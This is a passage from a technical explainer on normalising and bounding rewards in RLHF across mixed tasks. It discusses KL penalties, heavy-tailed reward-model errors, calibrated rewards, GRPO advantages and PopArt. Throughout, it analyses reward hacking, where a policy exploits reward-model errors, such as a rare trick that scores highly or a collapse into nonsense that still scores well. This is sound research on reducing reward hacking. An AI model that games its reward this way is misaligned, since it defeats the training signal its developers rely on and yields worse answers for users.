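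In the experiments, the reward came from checklists, with a language model checking each item. GPT-4.1 refined each checklist by comparing two answers, either from a strong model or from a weaker one. Using the strong model's answers raised the trained policy's win rate from 33.5% to 36.8% on general prompts, from 22.4% to 26.5% on health and from 39.1% to 42.2% on finance. These were separate training runs, so they don't show how a shared reward model would behave.

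More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma_u\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and prompts from coding, mathematics and other subjects. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ selection reached closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well. That 500-fold increase raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

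This suggests that in a mixture, the useful amount of divergence is similar across tasks unless their datasets differ enormously in size or relevance. But under a shared KL penalty, the optimal policy diverged 16 times as much on task A as on task B, only because their reward scales differed.

### One cut-off for every task

Some training methods sample many answers, keep those that score above a cut-off, and fine-tune the policy on them. If the cut-off is the same number of points for every task, the task with the widest spread fills the training set. The table uses tasks A and B from earlier, with average scores of 3 and −1 and equal numbers of answers.

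| Answers kept | Passing on A | Passing on B | A's share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 points above the task's mean | 6.7% | about one in a billion | nearly 100% |
| At least 1 point above the task's mean | 31% | 2.3% | 93% |
| Raw score of at least 1 | 84% | 0.003% | nearly 100% |
| Top 5% of each task | 5% | 5% | 50% |

Subtracting each task's mean removes the offset but leaves the difference in scale. High scores on task A also overstate the quality of the answers. Answers that pass the 3-point cut-off score an average of 3.9 points above A's mean, but if half of A's variance is error, only 1.9 of those points reflect quality.

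A fixed cut-off makes more sense when the scores have a natural dividing line. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026), which studies a model that produces text and images, used a score whose distribution had two peaks. The cut-off fell between them and kept 57% of 357,300 samples. Even there, fine-tuning on those samples worked less well than weighting all the samples by reward. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no such dividing line that holds across tasks.

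Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the best answer to each prompt, because neither offset nor scale affects which answer scores highest. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) do this in *RAFT* because reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. They repeatedly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the best of $K$ answers, which raised its average reward from 0.77 to 2.18 with $K=8$ and to 2.33 with $K=32$. But every prompt contributes an answer, even if all its answers are bad or the reward model can barely distinguish between them.

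### One outlier in a batch

A single extreme score can also distort an ordinary reinforcement learning update. In a batch of 512 answers, half from each task, subtracting each task's mean gives advantages with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer on task A and scores it 50 points above the mean.

If the answers push the weights in unrelated directions and equally hard per point of advantage, the outlier's contribution has a length of 50, while the other 511 contributions have a combined length of about 33. Task B's 256 answers have a combined length of about 8.

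Dividing by the batch's standard deviation leaves these proportions unchanged. The outlier raises the standard deviation from about 1.5 to 2.6, which shrinks every other advantage by 45%. A typical answer on task B goes from an advantage of 0.34 to 0.19, although nothing about task B has changed. The outlier still gets an advantage of about 19. (No score, however extreme, could push it much above $\sqrt{512}$, or about 23.)

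Other common safeguards have the same side effect. If developers cap the length of the whole gradient, an outlier that triggers the cap scales down every task's update. If they leave the rewards unnormalised and rely on Adam, the outlier inflates the running average of squared gradients, so later updates are smaller too.

GRPO limits the damage from an extreme score to one prompt. In a group of 16 answers, an extreme outlier gets an advantage of at most $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and the other 15 all get about −0.26, whether they are good or bad. The policy learns only to imitate the outlier on that prompt, but the other groups keep their usual advantages.

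*Magistral* (2025), a paper on Mistral AI's reasoning model, reports no significant difference between normalising advantages over a minibatch, normalising them over each group, and not normalising them at all. However, its rewards came from programmed checks and had a narrow, fixed range, so no answer could get an extreme score, such as 50 points above the rest.

### Light and heavy tails

How often such outliers occur depends on the tail of the score distribution. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

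$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\qquad\text{for every } s>0.$$

Normal distributions have light tails, while lognormal distributions and power laws have heavy ones. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and response quality is not, an extremely high score almost always comes from one very large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can't be relied on in that case. Let $Q$ be the distribution of rewards under the reference model, with a heavy upper tail and a finite mean. Then for any target $m$, however high, and any $\varepsilon>0$, however small, there is a distribution $P$ with

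$$\mathbb{E}_P[X]>m\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)<\varepsilon.$$

A policy can produce $P$ by changing the probabilities of answers according to their rewards alone. The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of rewards above it to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, at a cost of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P_Q(X>t)}.$$

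With a heavy tail, $-\log P_Q(X>t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost approaches zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose a reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy. The trained policy can raise the average reward by at least 10 points by giving answers that score over 1,000 points 1% of the time, up from one time in a billion. This requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the reference policy. With answers that score over a million points, the same gain requires only 0.0003 nats. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points would require at least 50 nats.

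If true quality has a light tail, such a small divergence can barely change average quality. Reward can therefore grow without limit while average quality stays at the reference model's level. This result doesn't require error and quality to be independent.

Kwa and colleagues' more hopeful result does require independence. If error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. The reason is that the optimal policy's weighting factor splits in two,

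$$e^{(u+\xi)/\beta}=e^{u/\beta}\,e^{\xi/\beta},$$

so the distribution of quality shifts exactly as it would if there were no error. The error uses up divergence but does not lower quality.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Training can't reinforce an answer that the policy never samples, and it may never sample an answer with a probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues also point out that these policies are only one family of high-reward policies. A bounded reward would rule out the unlimited growth.

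### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how quickly a power-law tail falls off.

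The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. One outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found none that a policy could exploit at low KL divergence. Giving the best sequence 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

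This is fairly weak evidence about training. A sample of 16,000 can't show what happens once in a million answers, and a long training run may sample millions. The Llama texts began with five random tokens, so they don't represent coding, chat or any other task. The relevant tail is also that of the error, which nobody observes directly, although a light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely.

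Light-tailed error alone also doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent. In their example, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one point of average quality and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. A mediocre answer needs only a three-standard-deviation error to score about 6, while an accurately scored answer must be six standard deviations better than average, which is much rarer. Among answers with very high scores, average quality therefore falls back to that of an ordinary answer.

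Majka and El-Mhamdi show that dependence between error and quality can also make heavy-tailed errors more harmful. In their example, average quality is 1, and huge errors are most likely on bad answers. Among answers that score above 100, average quality is about 0.001 when the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls as $x^{-1.5}$, and about 0.0001 when it falls as $x^{-2}$. Quality is lower with the lighter tail, so measuring the tail alone isn't enough to predict how much quality will fall.

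*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards whose tails fall roughly as $e^{-x^\theta}$, where $\theta=2$ is like a normal distribution and $\theta<1$ is heavy-tailed. The expected highest reward among $n$ sampled answers then grows as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 16 answers to 10,000 multiplies this by 1.8 for $\theta=2$ and by 11 for $\theta=0.5$.

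They propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right],\qquad\alpha>1.$$

This penalizes a model much more heavily than KL does for making a few rare answers vastly more likely, and it keeps the average reward finite at any fixed divergence for the reward tails studied.

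To test it, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a learned reward, after raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This keeps the answers in the same order, but the eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. Some of that stability may come from a stricter penalty, because Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL and the experiments used the same $\beta$ for both.

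Zhang, Li and colleagues used a transformation to make the tails heavy, and they acknowledge that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In another experiment, however, heavier tails appeared without such a transformation when a policy learned to exploit weaknesses in a released reward model, so tails that look light before training may become heavier during it.

### What changes when tasks are pooled

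If task $t$ supplies a share $p_t$ of the answers, the tail of the pooled scores is

$$P(X>x)=\sum_t p_t\,P_t(X>x).$$

If one task's reward scores are heavy-tailed, the pooled scores are too, however small the task's share of the prompts. A developer could easily miss the heavy tail, because a task with 1% of the prompts contributes only 160 answers to a sample of 16,000.

A difference in scale between tasks can also be mistaken for a heavy tail. Tasks A and B both have normal scores, so their pool has a light tail. But after each task's mean is subtracted, about 28 times as many answers score more than four pooled standard deviations above zero as a normal distribution would predict. Practically all of them come from A, whose scores have the larger spread.

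With enough different scales, the pool can even be truly heavy-tailed when the scores on every prompt are normal. Here the theorem for a single prompt does not carry over, because a policy chooses its answers but not its prompts. If the standard deviation on prompt $x$ is $\sigma_x$, the most that an average divergence of $K$ can add to the average reward is

$$\sqrt{2K\,\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x^2]}.$$

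This goes to zero with $K$ as long as the average variance is finite. Testing whether the KL penalty can fail in this way therefore requires looking at the tails of the reward distribution for individual prompts, which takes many sampled answers per prompt.

If one task's rewards are heavy-tailed within prompts, the policy can exploit that task while behaving normally on all the others. The average reward over the mixture would rise sharply and the average divergence would hardly move, so you couldn't detect the problem from either figure. The theorem doesn't imply that performance on the other tasks would drop, but it would if the outliers dominated the batches or the exploit spread through the shared weights.

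Pooling tasks can also destroy the independence between error and quality that the hopeful result needs. Suppose error is independent of quality within each task but much larger on coding than on chat. The highest scores in the pool then go mostly to ordinary coding answers with large positive errors, ahead of excellent chat answers. This matters a great deal when developers filter answers by raw score, but less when they train a policy by comparing answers to the same prompt.

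## Do calibrated or bounded rewards prevent the failures?

Calibrated or bounded rewards prevent only some of the failures. A developer can convert each score into the estimated chance that the answer beats a baseline answer to the same prompt. This removes the offset between prompts and stops a single extreme score from dominating a batch. In experiments with PPO, it also delayed reward hacking considerably. But it only partly removes the difference in scale between tasks, and if the reward model gives the worse of two answers a higher score, that answer's converted score is higher too.

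### Scores as chances of winning

Xu and colleagues give each prompt $x$ a baseline answer $\bar y$ and replace the raw score of an answer $y$ with a calibrated reward:

$$R(x,y)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,\bar y)\big).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the estimated probability that people would prefer $y$ to the baseline. The baseline can be a good answer from existing training data or one the language model generated before reinforcement learning.

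Any offset $c(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels. Take tasks A and B again, with average scores of 3 and −1 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and suppose each baseline answer is average for its task.

| Raw score of the answer | Calibrated reward on A | Calibrated reward on B |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One standard deviation above | 0.88 | 0.62 |
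| Two standard deviations above | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The conversion also limits the influence of outliers. In the earlier batch of 512 answers, one answer on task A scored 50 points above the mean and outweighed the other 511 combined, by about 50 to 33. Its calibrated reward is just under 1, only half a point above the mean, so the other 511 now outweigh it by about 5.4 to 0.5.

The scales are still unequal. The calibrated rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.31 on A and 0.12 on B, so the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.7. B's rewards stay near 0.5 because the reward model gives similar scores to the answers on B. The logistic curve is almost straight there, with a slope of about 1/4, so it shrinks all narrow spreads by about the same factor. Two tasks with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05 would keep nearly all of their tenfold difference.

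Xu and colleagues argue that calibrated rewards are comparable across prompts. Equal rewards on two prompts do mean equal chances of winning, but they can mean different amounts of improvement, as in the bullet-point and knee questions.

The bound also affects which task the policy can exploit. In an earlier example, one in a thousand of the reference model's answers contained a trick that made the reward model score them four standard deviations above average. The next table shows how often the optimal policy would use the trick and how far it would diverge from the reference model, not counting the trick. Calibrated rewards span only one point, so they need a smaller KL penalty $\beta$ to move the policy as far.

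| Reward | $\beta$ | Divergence on A | Trick on A | Divergence on B | Trick on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 | 2.0 nats | 29% | 0.1 nats | 0.6% |
| Calibrated | 0.1 | 1.2 nats | 0.8% | 0.6 nats | 2.2% |
| Calibrated | 0.04 | 2.0 nats | 1.8% | 2.6 nats | 27% |

With $\beta=0.1$, the policy learns a reasonable amount on both tasks and rarely uses the trick, which no single $\beta$ achieves with the raw scores. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.04 restores the original divergence on A, but the policy now exploits B instead. On A, the trick earns a reward of almost 1, hardly more than the 0.98 for an honest answer two standard deviations above average. On B, the trick earns 0.88 and such an answer earns 0.73, so the trick is still worth using. The bound discourages the trick only on tasks whose scores reach the flat part of the curve, and B's rarely do.

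These are calculations for an idealised policy. Xu and colleagues trained on a real mixture of tasks but did not compare calibrated with raw rewards while holding everything else fixed. Coding still collapsed in their run with calibrated rewards but no judges.

### Subtracting a baseline, and the log-sigmoid

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, used the same kind of baseline without the logistic function. They sampled $k$ answers from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning and subtracted their average score:

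$$r_\phi(x,y)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_\phi(x,\bar y_j).$$

This removes the offset but doesn't change the scale or the outliers. Like any shift in offset, it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and GRPO would cancel it. With PPO, it can still reduce noise and make the value function easier to learn.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue, summaries and safety. With five baseline answers, human-assisted judges preferred the method to ordinary PPO on 32% of harmlessness prompts and preferred PPO on 15%, with the rest tied. On summaries, the margin over PPO was 3 points with one baseline answer, 15 with three and 28 with five. The harmlessness margin did not show this rise with more baseline answers. Each test used only about 100 prompts, so a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance.

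Shen, Zhang and colleagues also report that their method helped most on difficult prompts, which they identified by the low average scores of the baseline answers. But a low average may just reflect the prompt's arbitrary reward offset, so the experiment can't establish that the method helps most on difficult prompts.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes applying the logarithm of the logistic function:

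$$\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The reference score $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ can be the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the baseline answers' scores. The transformed reward levels off near zero for very good answers but keeps falling for bad ones, so improving a poor answer raises the reward more than improving a good one. The transformation is intended partly for adding several rewards together, because a sum of log-probabilities is high only if an answer does well on every property.

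The log-sigmoid can worsen the imbalance between tasks with different scales. An average answer is about two points below the 85th percentile on task A but only half a point below it on task B, and the curve is steeper at lower scores. Moving from an average answer to one a standard deviation better adds 1.46 to the reward on A and 0.28 on B, a ratio of about 5, compared with 4 for the raw scores. An extremely low score also remains an outlier because the reward has no lower bound.

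### Preference As Reward

The most detailed test of bounded rewards is by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), averages the estimated chance of winning over $M$ reference answers:

$$R_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,\bar y_m)\big).$$

With one reference answer, this is the same formula as the calibrated reward. Fu and colleagues normally used ten, but one worked about as well. Applying the logistic function to the raw score, without a reference answer, did much worse.

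They base the method on two principles. The reward should be bounded, because large rewards are hard for PPO's value function to predict and lead to unstable updates. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because low scores are safer to optimise than high ones. The logistic function is steepest at zero, which is about where the policy starts when compared with its own earlier answers. A curve that started slowly and levelled off abruptly gave lower win rates early on and reward hacking later.

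Most of the experiments used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, on the public dialogue dataset UltraFeedback. The reward model was the same size and picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with ordinary PPO and seven other remedies. The table gives selected win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark against the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for answer length. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the answers.

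| Reward used in PPO | After one full pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Score from a reward model made by averaging the weights of five | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

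By the end, the policy trained on raw scores had collapsed. When asked to outline a presentation on chips for aerospace, it produced florid nonsense about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. The policy trained with PAR was still good and stayed so through a second pass, while the policy trained with rescaling and the one trained with the averaged reward model both got worse.

However, every method reached about the same peak quality. Fu and colleagues picked the best checkpoints on a different test set, so PAR's final model could score slightly higher than its "best" one. A developer who stopped the ordinary run at the right time would have a model about as good as PAR's. PAR gives the developer a much longer period in which to stop, which is useful when checking quality is expensive. This would be especially useful in a mixture, where different tasks peak at different times, but Fu and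 colleagues did not train on one.

Clipping failed even though it also bounds the reward at any given moment. The clipping range followed the policy's own average, so the upper limit rose as the policy learned to get higher scores. PAR compares every answer with references from before training, and its upper limit stays fixed.

Parts of the comparison are less favourable to PAR than they look. The main runs used a very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.005). In a separate test with raw scores, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced hacking substantially, so the weak penalty explains part of the raw run's collapse. In the full AlpacaEval results, PAR leads rescaling by 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment, which is less than the lead of at least five percentage points over competing methods claimed in the abstract.

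The theory offers limited support. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the total reward that the value function has to predict. Their limit is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, but the experiments used $\gamma=1$, which makes it infinite. A simpler argument gives a finite limit, because a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. Fu and colleagues also prove that the logistic function gives the least noisy policy gradient, but only among rewards whose average is already the logistic win probability. The proof therefore doesn't show that the logistic function is better than another curve.

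The value function seems to matter. When Fu and colleagues used GRPO, which doesn't have one, they saw no reward hacking even with raw scores, and PAR was only slightly better late in training. Rescaling had no effect because GRPO's normalisation cancels it.

A curved transformation does change GRPO's advantages, though. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 20 points above the baseline. With raw scores, their advantages are −0.70, −0.58, −0.45 and 1.73, so the update reinforces only the outlier. With calibrated rewards, they are −1.57, −0.10, 0.60 and 1.07. The update now reinforces the third answer too, and its strongest effect is to discourage the worst one.

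### What the flat part of the curve costs

Raising an answer's lead over the baseline from one point to two adds 0.15 to its calibrated reward, while raising it from five points to six adds only 0.004. This smaller increase is useful if the reward model is unreliable at such high scores, but if the sixth point reflects a real improvement, the policy gets almost no extra reward for learning it.

Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's predicted chance of a response beating the reference answer agreed well with DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8, but above that the actual win rate fell suddenly. A prediction of 0.8 means the response scores only 1.4 points above the reference, where the logistic curve still has 64% of its maximum slope. The curve therefore slows the policy's pursuit of higher scores beyond this point but doesn't stop it, which fits Fu and colleagues' view that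 hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough.

On a task like A, an answer one standard deviation above average is past that point, while an answer on B has to be nearly three standard deviations above average to reach it. As training continues, A's updates shrink first and B supplies a larger share of the total update. Whether this helps depends on how reliable A's high scores are, which the curve doesn't take into account.

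Mixing sources of baseline answers can also create a new difference in scale between tasks. Suppose one task's baselines are expert answers that score four points above the policy's. Two policy answers four and three points below the baseline get rewards of 0.018 and 0.047, a difference of 0.03. If the lower answer tied with the baseline instead, the same one-point gap would produce a reward difference of 0.23. The task with expert baselines would therefore get updates about an eighth as large as a task whose baselines came from the policy's starting model, even with identical raw scores.

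Using a single sampled baseline also reintroduces some of the offset. On a prompt from task A, the policy's answers get an average reward of 0.22 if the sampled baseline is one standard deviation better than average, and 0.78 if it is one standard deviation worse. Xu and colleagues subtract the average reward of the whole batch, which does not remove such differences between prompts, so the differences add noise to the updates. Averaging over several baseline answers reduces the noise but requires generating and scoring more answers before training.

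A fixed baseline eventually becomes too easy to beat. Shen, Zhang and colleagues suggest a second round of training that uses the improved policy's answers as baselines. With a calibrated reward, that would move the policy back to the steep part of the curve. But if the policy has already begun to exploit the reward model, the new baselines will contain the exploit, and the policy will again have a strong incentive to take it further.

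### A wrong ranking stays wrong

Bounded rewards can make training more stable, but they can't make a wrong ranking right. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so whenever

$$r_\phi(x,y_1)>r_\phi(x,y_2),$$

it follows that $R(x,y_1)>R(x,y_2)$, whatever the baseline. The same holds for an average over several baselines and for the log-sigmoid. In Xu and colleagues' example from mathematics, a wrong answer scored 4.75 and the right one 4.59. If the right answer is also the baseline, the calibrated rewards are 0.54 and 0.50, and the policy still learns to prefer the wrong answer.

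When Xu and colleagues fine-tune on the best answer to each prompt, they use the calibrated reward to decide how strongly to train on that answer, not to choose it. In reinforcement learning with no KL penalty and unlimited exploration, a policy would reach the same top-scoring answers with or without the transformation.

Short of that limit, the transformation can change which policy earns more on average, even though it keeps the order of the answers. For example, one policy's answers might always tie with the baseline, while another's score 10 points above it a tenth of the time and one point below it otherwise. The second policy has the higher average raw score (0.1 against 0) but the lower average calibrated reward (0.34 against 0.50). Bounding therefore protects against rare, hugely overrated answers, but it would equally discourage a policy that was occasionally brilliant.

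Bounding does not protect against a common error that earns a modest score. If a reward model consistently scores confident but broken code one point above working code, that difference falls on the steepest part of the curve, where bounding compresses it least. The error remains, and because bounding shrinks larger differences elsewhere, the error can account for a larger share of the updates.

### Centring scores while training the reward model

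Changing the ranking requires changing the reward model itself. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add a penalty to its training loss. They start from the way a reward model computes a score, as the product of its final layer's weights $W$ and a vector $h(x,y)$ that represents the prompt and answer inside the network (the hidden state):

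$$r_\phi(x,y)=\|W\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. In their experiments, the length of $W$ stayed close to 1 throughout training. The Bradley–Terry loss kept widening the score gaps by pushing the hidden states of good and bad answers further apart, and the lengths of the hidden states became more varied. These lengths also differed between familiar and unfamiliar data. Hong and colleagues argue that this makes the reward model overconfident and less accurate on new kinds of answer.

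Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, penalises the squared average of all the scores in a batch of $N$ preference pairs:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BT}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r_\phi(x_i,y_{c,i})+r_\phi(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]\right)^{2}.$$

Hong and colleagues describe this as a penalty on extreme scores, and the gradient they give is proportional to each score. But differentiating the formula gives a gradient proportional to the batch's average score, so it pushes every answer's score equally in the same direction. A batch with scores of 10 and −10 therefore incurs no penalty. The penalty depends on the sum of the two scores in a pair, not the gap between them, so it limits offsets directly but affects the scale only through the network's shared weights. If tasks A and B fill equal parts of every batch, moving their average scores from 3 and −1 to 2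 and −2 would remove most of the penalty but leave the gap between them at 4.

In the experiments, the penalty nevertheless made the hidden states vary less in length, and the reward models generalised better. Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM in place of human judges and tested reward models on familiar and new prompts, with answers from familiar and new language models. An ordinary reward model's rank correlation with ArmoRM fell from 0.71 on new prompts to 0.59 when the answers also came from new models. The penalised reward models agreed best with ArmoRM in all four settings. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, its ArmoRM score kept rising with the penalised reward model but stalled halfway through with the ordinary one.

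On a larger reward model and a standard benchmark, RM-Bench, the penalty mostly traded accuracy on easy pairs for accuracy on pairs with subtle differences.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Hard pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The trade may be worthwhile, because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how good the resulting policy will be. No task clearly benefited, though. With $\lambda=0.001$, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.1% on chat and from 53.4% to 53.9% on code, but fell from 62.1% to 61.2% on mathematics and from 95.9% to 95.4% on safety.

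The policy trained on that reward model won 9.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 8.4% for the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, and its answers were about 40% shorter. The reinforcement learning algorithm compared each answer with others to the same prompt, which already cancels any offset they share, so the shorter answers must come from changes in how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt or how far apart it scores them.

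A related penalty was less successful for a reward model that scores answers about images as well as text. *BaseReward* (2025) tests a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. This centres each pair separately, so it acts more directly on prompt offsets. After trying weights up to 0.1, the developers left the penalty out of their standard training.

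## Which mean and standard deviation should rewards be normalised by?

Calibrating rewards reduces the difference in scale between tasks but does not eliminate it. Developers can remove the rest by dividing each reward by a standard deviation, though they have to decide which rewards to measure it over. For a mixture of tasks, the most defensible choice is to subtract the mean reward for each prompt and divide by the standard deviation over the whole task. This stops a task from dominating merely because its scores are widely spread, without magnifying trivial differences between answers to one prompt. However, the measured benefits are small, and nearly all the evidence comes from programmed checks rather than learned reward models.

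### Separate statistics for each Atari game

The idea of normalising each task separately comes from work on programs that play video games. DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play a range of Atari games, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 because scores differ so much between games. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping changes the goal. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, but the clipped reward is 1, so the program learns to collect frequent rewards rather than large ones.

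Their alternative, PopArt, leaves the rewards alone and rescales what the value function has to predict. The value of a situation $s$ is written as

$$v(s)=\sigma\,n(s)+\mu,\qquad n(s)=w^\top h(s)+b,$$

where $h(s)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer and $n(s)$ is a normalised prediction. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are running estimates for the returns, the total rewards still to come. After each new return $G$, the algorithm moves $\mu$ a small fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards $G$, does the same for the average of $G^2$, and computes $\sigma$ from the two.

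Changing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would normally disturb every prediction the network makes. Suppose $\mu=100$, $\sigma=10$ and the network's normalised prediction is 2, so it expects a return of 120. If the statistics move to 110 and 20, the same output would mean 150. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment:

$$w'=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w,\qquad b'=\frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}.$$

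The normalised prediction drops to 0.5, but the unnormalised prediction stays at 120. Each new return updates the statistics before the network learns from it, so a sudden huge return is divided by a larger $\sigma$. With $\kappa=0.0001$, normalised targets stay between about $-100$ and $100$.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, extended the method to one agent that plays 57 Atari games. The value function has a separate output for each game $i$, with its own $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. The policy gets no label for the game, and its update is proportional to

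$$\frac{G-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}-n_i(s)=\frac{G-v_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

The mean cancels here, so it only makes the value function easier to train. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ balances the games' contributions to the policy's updates.

Hessel and colleagues scored each game so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. PopArt raised the median score over the 57 games from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards, and from 0.3% to 107.0% with the original rewards. It helped even with clipped rewards because returns also depend on how often a game gives rewards and how well the agent plays.

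This is by far the largest effect of normalisation in the studies discussed here, but the conditions were extreme. Rewards in Atari games can differ a thousandfold, compared with fourfold for the scores on tasks A and B. The game score was also the actual goal, so the agent had no flawed proxy to exploit.

### Per-prompt, batch and task normalisation

The main versions of GRPO all subtract the average reward $\mu_x$ on prompt $x$, but they differ in what they divide by:

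$$A_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{r-\mu_x}{\sigma_x},\qquad A_{\text{batch}}=\frac{r-\mu_x}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}},\qquad A_{\text{task}}=\frac{r-\mu_x}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the rewards on one prompt, as in ordinary GRPO. $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ is the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the batch's rewards from task $t$.

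Task A's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and task B's have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The whole batch has a standard deviation of about 2.5.

| Divisor | Typical advantage on A | Typical advantage on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 |
| Batch | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Task | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt | 1 | 1 |

Batch normalisation divides both tasks by the same number, so A's advantages remain four times as large as B's. Adam already cancels a constant factor on the whole gradient, so dividing by the batch standard deviation has almost the same effect as not dividing at all. Task and prompt normalisation give the same result as each other here only because every prompt in a task has the same spread of rewards.

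Some methods also subtract a shared mean, which adds noise and makes the imbalance harder to notice. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a team of language-model agents shares one mean and standard deviation, some agents' gradients can become inflated. The same algebra applies to tasks. If A and B both used the batch's mean and standard deviation, their average squared advantages would be 1.31 and 0.69, but 94% of B's figure would come from the offset between its own mean and the batch's. Without the offsets, the figures are 0.65 and 0.04. A developer who monitors only the size of the advantages could conclude that B is getting a fair share of training when it is mostly getting noise.

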